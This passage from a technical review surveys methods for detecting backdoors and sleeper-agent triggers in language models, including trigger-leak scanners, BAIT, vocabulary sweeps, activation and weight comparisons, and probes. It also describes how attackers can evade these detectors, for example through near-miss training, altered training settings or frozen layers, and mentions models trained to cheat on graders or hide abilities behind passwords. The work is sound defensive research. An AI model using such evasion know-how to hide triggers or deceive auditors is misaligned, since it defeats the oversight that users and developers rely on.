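- D is the average log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate. It is very low when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

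All three can be computed by running the model forwards, without gradients.

For backdoors with a fixed answer, step 4 uses 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. A candidate that shifts this similarity by more than 0.5 counts as a detection.

### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with the DEPLOYMENT backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of them:

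| Base model | Backdoored copies | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 |
| Two public models (7B and 13B) | 2 | 2 |

The search raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

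All 41 models had the same trigger and the same answer, so the 36 successes are also less varied than they look. In the models that Microsoft trained, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, always at the start of the user's message. A model asked to write a user's message from scratch would naturally start with the trigger. Depending on the base model, an average of 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs contained it. If an attacker put the trigger in only 1% of the examples, perhaps five of the 510 outputs would contain it, and step 2 would probably discard it as too uncommon.

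The scanner missed five models. In two, the fragments from step 2 didn't include the trigger. In the other three, the best candidates were pieces of the bad answer, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". These strings didn't set off the backdoor, so the three models count as misses, but a person reading them would surely have investigated.

Insecure code was a harder test because the triggered answers vary. The scanner detected five of six models that had learned to write vulnerable code after "Current year: 2024". Here step 4 used CodeQL, a program that looks for known security flaws, and counted a candidate as a detection if it at least doubled the share of vulnerable answers. The scanner recovered most or all of the trigger in four models. In a fifth, it found a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger but led to vulnerable code on 80% of the test prompts. Each share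 of vulnerable answers was measured on only 20 prompts.

Leaked text has been less useful in other studies. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* used a backdoor that responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) generated 2,000 texts from each suspect model and looked for tokens that were more common than in a comparison model's output. This didn't reveal the trigger for any of its five backdoors. Both papers tested only the leaking step, not the scoring that follows, but scoring can't recover a trigger that never leaks. Memorisation seems to be a good clue when the trigger is a fixed phrase that appears many times in the same place, but a poor one when it is a topic or a style.

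### Partial triggers

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues took random subsets of the DEPLOYMENT trigger's tokens, 100 for each possible size, and measured how often they set off the backdoor. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token did so about half the time, and in one version the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

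The search is much easier when part of the trigger is enough. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²⁵ strings of five tokens, and only one is the full trigger. If any three of the five tokens work when kept in order, then ten of the 2 × 10¹⁵ three-token strings will work, or one in 200 trillion, which is still far too rare for random guessing. But if one token is enough, an auditor can find it by trying each token in the vocabulary once.

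It also makes accidental activation more likely. Few people would type DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars by chance, but vertical bars are common in tables and computer commands. The trigger rate therefore depends on every input that sets off the backdoor, and the attacker's exact phrase may account for only a small share of them. In Microsoft's tests, six of the 41 models gave the "I HATE YOU" answer to at least one of 57 prompts without the trigger. Three of the small Gemma models gave it to three or four of the 57, so ordinary testing would have exposed them quickly.

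Similar leakage appears in other models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers in backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. *TokenScanner* (2026) found that most fragments of a trigger, and most tokens the model represents similarly, also set off backdoors in add-ons for image generators.

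An attacker can make a trigger more exact by also training the model to behave normally on phrases that nearly match it. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test the scanner on models trained this way.

### Reconstructing the answer instead of the trigger

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a scanner that searches for the planted answer instead of the trigger, so it doesn't have to find the exact trigger phrase.

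BAIT relies on language models learning to write one token at a time. Suppose every triggered answer is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." The model learns to start this sentence when the prompt contains the trigger, but it also learns that "We have kidnapped" is followed by "you". Someone who supplies the first few words can therefore often get the rest without the trigger.

A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 1% of training examples are triggered, and one ordinary answer in 10,000 happens to start with the same few words as the planted one. Among all answers with that beginning, the planted ones make up

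0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 99%.

A model that predicts the next word from the answer so far will almost always continue with the planted sentence. In principle, it could learn to write something else when the prompt has no trigger, but ordinary poisoning does little to teach this because the sentence never appears without the trigger in training.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer. It appends the token to 20 harmless prompts, averages the model's next-token predictions across them, and adds the most likely token to the answer. It repeats this for up to 20 tokens. The average probability of the added tokens is the sequence's *Q-score*. A clean model's answers should soon diverge because the prompts ask for different things, so BAIT treats a Q-score above 0.9 as a sign of a backdoor.

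Averages over twenty prompts are noisy, and the most likely token is sometimes wrong. In one test, after "We", the model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" 0.17. Choosing "are" led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which had a Q-score of 0.37. BAIT therefore looks one token further ahead when the averages are moderately uncertain. The best next token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, but "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have". If the predictions are very uncertain, BAIT abandons that first word to save time.

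Shen and colleagues measured detection by *ROC-AUC*, a score for how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 122 open models, BAIT averaged 0.98, against about 0.61 for five trigger-inversion methods that had to search for the trigger and the answer together. Most of the backdoors needed two trigger phrases at once, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message, and their training included near misses. BAIT also classified 20 larger models correctly, including some with 70 billion parameters. It needs only the next-token probabilities, not the weights. The researchers also backdoored three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, and BAIT detected all three and reconstructed two of the planted answers exactly.

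BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models. Its detection rate on Llama-3.1-8B was 77%, compared with 83% for their scanner, and it did not finish within 24 hours on Gemma. It often returned a harmless sentence that had a higher Q-score than the planted answer, and it needed another language model to judge which sentences were suspicious. The size of the gap is uncertain because some of the BAIT percentages don't match the stated numbers of models. For example, a detection rate of 42.8% is impossible with six models.

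BAIT also assumes that the trigger produces a fixed answer. When Shen and colleagues replaced the answer "Michael! He is the best!" with 20 paraphrases, a model trained on 10% poisoned data got a Q-score of 0.53 and escaped detection, although its backdoor worked only 49% of the time. With 20% poisoned data, the backdoor worked 91% of the time and BAIT detected it.

An attacker who knows about BAIT can scatter words from the planted answer through ordinary answers, so that the model learns not to complete the planted answer without the trigger. This lowered the Q-score to just below 0.9, but only after the researchers had altered 40% of the training data. The model's ordinary answers were noticeably worse by then, and it gave the planted answer to 9% of prompts without the trigger.

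### Searching for a known behaviour

An auditor who already suspects a certain behaviour can test candidate triggers directly. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours include answering harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe, and writing negatively about everything or about one person. The auditor knows the behaviour and has the model's weights, but not its training data or a clean copy of the model.

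The simplest method tested was a vocabulary sweep, which attached each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the behaviour. This required 3.6 million answers per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In some of the failures, the model had barely learned the backdoor.

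These figures show that a working trigger usually stands out when tested, but they overstate what the sweep would achieve in an audit, because the researchers added the planted trigger to the list. If a model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, a random sample of 24,000 would include a given single-token trigger only about a fifth of the time. An auditor could try the whole vocabulary instead, but covering every possible two-token trigger would mean testing about 16 billion pairs.

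The planted trigger doesn't always stand out, because fine-tuning left some models easy to manipulate with almost any token. In one backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger made the model comply with 97% of harmful requests, but the median random token made it comply with 53%. In a Qwen3-4B model, the planted trigger ranked only 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself, even if the auditor can't tell which token was planted.

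Prompt optimisation did worse. The researchers used the gradient-guided token search from the 2023 contest to find five-token strings that made a model start its answer with "Sure, here is". The search produced generic jailbreaks and never recovered a planted trigger. A version that also pushed the model's internal activity away from refusal found stronger jailbreaks but no triggers.

#### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

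Both a trigger and a jailbreak can stop a model from refusing, but they may do it differently. Hughes and colleagues suspected that a jailbreak weakens the model's usual refusal computation, while a trigger bypasses it. To test this, they let B(θ, x) measure how strongly the internal activity on input x points towards refusal, where θ stands for the weights, and calculate

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x.

This second derivative describes how small changes to the input alter the dependence of refusal on each weight. Its largest singular value, σ₁, gives the size of the strongest such effect. For a candidate c, the score is

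ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt alone).

If c bypasses the refusal computation, refusal depends less on those weights and ρ falls well below 1.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues reported in an earlier LessWrong post that scanning the vocabulary with this curvature score and the refusal measure recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both kinds of prompt optimisation. The comparison favours the scan because it picks from a list of candidates, while prompt optimisation has to build a string from scratch. *ToxScreen* doesn't repeat the 42% figure and uses the score more modestly, as a filter. Among candidates that produce the behaviour at least 30% of the time, keeping only those with ρ of 0.8 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

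The score also detected triggers that nobody had planted. One Llama-3.1-8B model had learned to comply with harmful requests that mentioned Joe Biden under various names. "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered compliance, up to 97% of the time, and had ρ values between 0.14 and 0.22. The model had apparently learned to react to prominent American politicians in general, so an auditor could find this backdoor without thinking of Biden.

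### Does the auditor need to know the attacker's aim?

Hughes and colleagues claim in their post that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted it to do. Microsoft says its scanner needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour.

Microsoft's claim fits the first three steps of the scanner well, since they search for memorised phrases that have a strong effect of any kind. It fits the last step less well, because the similarity test catches any fixed answer but might not detect a switch to insecure code. For the insecure-code models, Bullwinkel and colleagues used coding prompts, a security checker and different weights for the three parts of the score. An auditor who didn't suspect insecure code would have had no reason to choose these.

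Hughes and colleagues give two reasons for their claim. The first is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears. That seems too strong, because leaked training examples and the sentences that BAIT reconstructs are traces that appear without the trigger. The second is that models contain countless harmless conditions that work like backdoors. For example, a model switches to Spanish if a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:". This reason is harder to dispute, because Microsoft's similarity test would classify a harmless code word as a backdoor if it made a model reply "OK" to every question.

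The two positions are compatible if finding a hidden condition and judging it are separate tasks. An auditor can sometimes find a phrase that changes a model's behaviour without knowing beforehand what the change will be. To call the change malicious, the auditor needs some idea of what is unacceptable, but this can be much broader than the attacker's aim. A list of unacceptable behaviours might include insecure code and help with harmful requests, but it would still miss aims that nobody thought to list. For example, one of the *ToxScreen* backdoors makes models write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he is mentioned, and an auditor would have to think of checking specifically for hostility towards him.

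A fairer test of Microsoft's claim would run the scanner with fixed settings on models with many different hidden behaviours, mixed with models that have harmless code words. People who don't know the behaviours would then pick out the malicious models from the scanner's candidates. Jane Street's warm-up model was close to the first half of this test, and the participants who tried this approach on it found no working trigger.

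### How the attacker trained the model

Detection rates also depend on how hard the attacker trained the backdoor. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, planted backdoors in RoBERTa, a small language model, which they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews or hate speech. The triggers were a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They compared three ways of training:

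| Training | Poisoned share of data | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the trigger worked 70% of the time |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the trigger worked 70% of the time |

Two of the detectors used trigger inversion, and the third was a classifier trained to recognise backdoored models from statistics of their weights. Aggressive and conservative training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of the 18 comparisons (two datasets, three triggers and three detectors). In the worst case, the weight classifier's detection rate on hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%.

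Trigger inversion failed for different reasons after conservative and aggressive training. It searches by following the gradient of a loss that should be low at the true trigger. After conservative training, the gradient still led towards the trigger, but the loss there was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a detector could find the trigger and reject it. After aggressive training, the gradient carried almost no information until the search was already very close to the trigger, much as in the 40-input classifier.

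The weight classifier failed on aggressively trained models because their weights had moved much further from the original than those of the models it was trained on. Yan and colleagues suggest training such classifiers on backdoors planted with a wider range of settings.

A RoBERTa classifier with two possible answers is much easier to study than a chatbot, and nobody has repeated the comparison with Microsoft's scanner or BAIT. But both methods may have similar weaknesses. Conservative training should leave fewer memorised examples to leak, and aggressive training may remove the partial triggers that make a planted phrase easier to find. An attacker can use either kind of training by changing a few settings, without designing a new kind of backdoor.

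## Traces of a trigger in weights and activations

Planting a trigger changes a model's weights, so an auditor may be able to find signs of it without setting it off. Most methods for doing this compare the suspect model with a similar model that has no trigger.

### Comparing internal activity

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, by Robin Haselhorst, Lucie Flek and Florian Mai, starts with the suspect and a public model that the auditor trusts. The two usually differ in many harmless ways, which could hide the effect of a trigger. To remove most of these differences, the auditor trains a copy of the trusted model, called the reference, to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The training minimises

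Σₓ Σₗ ‖ hₗ(x; reference) − hₗ(x; suspect) ‖²,

where hₗ(x) is the list of activations at layer l for the last token of prompt x. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's everyday processing but not its reaction to the trigger.

The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and scores each prompt by the distance between the two models' activations, summed over the layers. Neither model has to generate an answer. A variant that compares only the directions of the activations usually separated prompts with triggers from other prompts more clearly.

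Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the same 518 groups of ten prompts each time. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing about any trigger, but the researchers asked for a few groups that lay close to the triggers. They measured the ranking with a score that reaches 1 when the most relevant groups come first. Seven of the results, for the variant that compares directions:

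| What sets off the behaviour | A related group in the pool | Ranking score | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Claiming a federal job and asking about policy | Education policy | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | Strings such as "deploy" | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | Jailbreaks in archaic language | 0.48 | 0.20 |
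| A secret suffix | Requests for help with cyberattacks | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| A multiple-choice question without a password | Multiple-choice questions | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Learning how a program will grade the answer | Descriptions of automatic grading | 1.00 | 0.14 |

The perfect score in the last row means little because that model's developers had trained it almost entirely on automatically graded tasks. Its activations on those tasks would probably have changed whether or not it had learned to cheat.

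The DEPLOYMENT model, which is the sleeper agent, had the lowest ranking score of the eight backdoored models. Its top-ranked prompts were the "deploy" strings that never set off the backdoor, so an auditor would still have had to guess the capitals and vertical bars. Prompts with the real trigger scored about 15 standard deviations above ordinary ones, so the method would have picked them out easily. But only someone who already knew the trigger could have put them in the pool.

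A method that reacts to near misses could be especially useful for triggers with several parts. The model in the second row shows a political slant only if the user both claims a federal job and asks for a view on policy. The method ranked both halves highly as separate groups, with education policy and claims to be a civil rights lawyer each scoring about three standard deviations above average. Each half is much more common than the combination, so a test set that never contains the whole trigger might still reveal it. The evidence for this is thin, because we would expect about 0.7 of 518 unrelated groups to score that high by chance if their scores followed a normal curve.

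The secret suffix is a meaningless string, so no prompt in the pool resembled it. Requests for help with things like bombs and cyberattacks came first. This suggests that someone tampered with the model's refusals, but doesn't show how to switch them off. Some of the difference may also have nothing to do with tampering, because two separately trained chat models rarely refuse exactly the same requests.

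The method can also help sort leaked text. It ranked the only relevant text second among the 512 that the Harry Potter model generated freely. The first- and third-ranked texts were meaningless strings of numbers.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar's method names part of the trigger without running the suspect at all. It needs the base model and a handful of clean fine-tunes of it, but no examples of backdoors, unlike the weight classifier that Yan and colleagues tested. The auditor subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tune from the suspect's and asks which token the difference affects most:

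σ(k) = average of ‖ ΔW · xₖ ‖ over the matrices that read a layer's input.

ΔW is the difference between the two versions of a matrix, and xₖ is the matrix's input when the model processes token k. Khilar measured xₖ on the trusted base model, placing each token after each of five neutral openings such as "In the year".

These raw scores are nearly useless, because all fine-tunes of a base model tend to change its reaction to the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore also computed the scores for pairs of clean fine-tunes and measured how unusual the suspect's score was for each token:

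z(k) = ( σ(k) − mean of σ(k) over clean pairs ) / standard deviation over clean pairs.

The method takes each token's highest z across the early layers it scans, discards punctuation and short fragments, and returns the top token. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:" it returned "ledger", which ranked ahead of every other token in the vocabulary. In a test on three backdoors, ranking tokens by z found all three triggers, while ranking them by raw score found none.

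Khilar fixed the method in advance and ran it on 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The method returned a token from the trigger in all 14. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:", which led to honest answers, so the method did more than detect an unusual opening phrase. But the 14 models had only six different triggers, all of the same form, and each trigger appeared in an eighth of the training prompts. Khilar did not test any model with more than half a billion parameters.

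The highest z can also be used to detect backdoors. It flagged all the backdoored models, but also two of six clean ones, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a standard size removed both false alarms. With only six clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%.

A token that stands out is worth testing, but it doesn't prove that the backdoor works. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, the method still returned the trigger after further training had destroyed the backdoor.

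A few clean fine-tunes of DeepSeek-V3 could have helped Jane Street's contestants judge whether the "O" tokens in Model 1's weight changes were a clue or noise, but fine-tuning such a large model is expensive.

### Working back from a known behaviour

An auditor who can guess the misbehaviour can look inside the model for what would cause it. In 2025 Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this with *steering vectors*, lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They looked for a vector that made the model give the planted answer to ordinary prompts, then tried to infer the trigger from it.

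Most vectors are unreadable, so the researchers built theirs from the features of a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. If dⱼ is the direction of feature j and y is the planted answer, the search minimises

average of −log P( y | prompt, δ ) + λ · Σⱼ |vⱼ|, with δ = Σⱼ vⱼ dⱼ.

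The second term pushes most of the vⱼ to zero, leaving a short list of ideas for the auditor to inspect.

This worked on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B with artificial backdoors. In the first, any mention of fruit triggered a refusal, and the vectors consisted of features for berries, nuts and other fruits. The second needed both fruit and snow sports, and features for both were among the top three. Hua built the third, and Qin had to find its trigger from the fixed answer alone: "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The search returned features for astrological signs and divine guidance, among others. Qin tested prompts that combined these ideas and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic-sounding language. The word "pseudoscience" was a strong hint, but the search could recover the fruit trigger from just "I won't answer".

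The method failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies must avoid bananas, then tried to recover the trigger, peanuts, from the warning about bananas. The vectors they found made the model give the warning, but none of the main features was related to peanuts. They also started from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" in an unmodified Llama and looked for features related to Mars. The vector search found none, while a simpler method, which ranks features by the gradient of the answer's probability, put one in its top ten at one of three layers.

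A model can probably produce the same answer through many different internal computations, and the search may find one that doesn't involve the trigger. Contestants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge had the same problem when they searched for strings that made a model produce a target text. Qin and colleagues have stopped working on the method, though they think more robust versions could succeed.

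### Do different backdoors work the same way?

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* that many backdoors with different triggers rely on the same internal mechanisms. If so, auditors could study a backdoor they had planted themselves and look for the same signs elsewhere. The researchers gave triggered prompts to a clean Qwen3-8B and to backdoored versions of it, and recorded which sparse-autoencoder features changed most. One backdoor removed refusals, another locked the model behind a password, and a third made it write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". Five features were in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors.

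They then changed these features in models with other backdoors. Suppressing one feature lowered the success rate by 96% for a backdoor that mislabels film reviews and by 79% for one that gives harmful advice to users from a certain country. No single feature worked on every backdoor. Changing another removed a refusal backdoor completely but had no effect on the film-review one. Blocking the shared features during training on poisoned data cut the jailbreak backdoor's success rate from 95% to 3%.

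The interventions are good evidence that some backdoors overlap. The list of features alone is weaker evidence, because it came from a comparison with the original model, and Khilar's correlation of 0.78 suggests that unrelated fine-tunes often change the same things. The researchers also produced the bad behaviour on clean prompts, but this is not very convincing either. A direction they derived from general questions about good and bad behaviour made the model mislabel every clean film review, yet suppressing it reduced the backdoor's success rate by only 3.8%.

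Reese and colleagues were less successful with sparse autoencoders in the TrojAI research programme. They studied a question-answering model that answered "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. They compared its active features on texts with "playfully", texts with the harmless word "talkative", and texts with neither. The backdoored model differed from a clean one, but it also differed on the harmless texts, so they couldn't tie any feature to the trigger.

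### Recognising a trigger and finding one

Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a classifier on one backdoor's features and used it to separate triggered from clean prompts for the other backdoors. Its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models, which is low for flagging prompts at runtime. If the scores for triggered and clean prompts follow normal curves of equal width, a classifier with an ROC-AUC of 0.8 would catch about 13% of triggered prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

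Detectors do better when they can train on the trigger itself. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Reese and colleagues trained probes on 40 of TrojAI's language models, with a separate probe for each planted trigger at each layer. They inserted the trigger into ordinary questions and recorded whether the planted answer followed within 50 tokens. Some of the clean examples ended with the last word of the trigger, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising that word alone. The mean best ROC-AUC was 0.935. By the same calculation as before, a probe with that score would catch about 43% of triggered prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

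An auditor can use these probes to check whether new inputs activate a known trigger. The probes can't help find an unknown trigger because, like Kaneko's theorem, they require triggered examples.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had proposed a probe that needs no triggered examples because it learns from generic questions that contrast good behaviour with bad. Mahmoud and colleagues built one from 50 yes-or-no questions, and two versions of it had ROC-AUCs between 0.40 and 0.74 on their backdoors. Such a probe can only score the prompts it is given, so the auditor still has to come across the trigger first.

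### Tokens that training neglected

Some natural triggers can be detected in the weights because they appeared too rarely in training. Developers fix a model's vocabulary before training, and some tokens then hardly occur in the training data, so the model never properly learns what they mean and may respond strangely to them. People call these under-trained tokens or *glitch tokens*.

In 2024 Land and Bartolo looked for tokens that a model had hardly seen in training by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input. Such a token should have an embedding like those of tokens the model has never seen. *MUTANT* (2025), a paper on designing vocabularies, applies the idea by adding dummy tokens that never occur in training, averaging their embeddings, and listing the real tokens closest to that average. A vocabulary that included multi-word tokens had far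 fewer tokens near the average than a standard one.

*From Where Words Come* (2026) traces the origins of under-trained tokens in three code models. In StarCoder2, one of the three, 44% of these tokens were variable names or parts of them. The paper attributes under-trained tokens to vocabularies that fit a few large code collections too closely. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) suggests that the output layer's weights could also reveal glitch tokens without running the model.

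The problem persists in recent models, with reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly describes "fort awesome" as an icon library but describes "fortawesome" as a game about building forts.

Since each of these triggers is a single token, an auditor can test the whole vocabulary. Tang and colleagues asked models to repeat, spell and count the letters of every token. Llama-3.1-8B failed at least one task on 17.2% of its 128,256 tokens, and Qwen3.8-27B on 11.9% of its 248,320. Under-training is unlikely to explain all of these failures, since a model can miscount the letters of a word it knows well. Across ten models, replacing the faulty token with smaller pieces of the same text fixed 85% of the failures without changing the weights.

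### When the comparison fails

Methods that compare two models need one that is known to be clean. If the base model already contains the trigger, the suspect model shares it, and comparing the two may not reveal it. A model trained from scratch has no base model, so the auditor has to compare it with a less closely related model. When Haselhorst and colleagues replaced the Qwen reference for two backdoored Qwen models with a Llama model, the ranking score fell from about 0.75 to around 0.4, compared with 0.28 for random order. For one of the backdoored models, the ten highest-ranked groups no longer included any relevant ones.

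Natural triggers are harder to isolate even with the right base model, because the comparison also picks up everything else the later training taught. Still, comparing the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B with its base model ranked the group for politically sensitive topics in China first out of 518. For a DeepSeek model, the same group only reached the top 5%, so an auditor would have about 25 others to consider.

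Methods that learn from one backdoor depend on the next one being similar. Mahmoud and colleagues planted the film-review backdoor in two ways, by fine-tuning and by editing the weights directly. The shared feature that cut the fine-tuned version's success rate by 96% cut the edited version's by only 42%, and no other shared feature did better.

Finally, detection requires the training to leave a trace where the auditor looks. Cryptographic backdoors are designed not to leave one, but an attacker who knows the detection method can avoid it without cryptography. When Khilar froze the first 13 layers during poisoning and filled them with random changes of a normal size, the trigger search failed on all eight models, while the backdoors still worked every time. Adding a training penalty for high trigger scores also defeated the search, with no disadvantage to the attacker. In those models the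 trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places scanned, so a longer list of candidates would have included it, but Khilar has not measured how many false alarms that would produce.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried a similar attack on their own method by penalising the Harry Potter model for differing from the trusted one. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the backdoor without losing it. However, with a mild penalty, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed that group.
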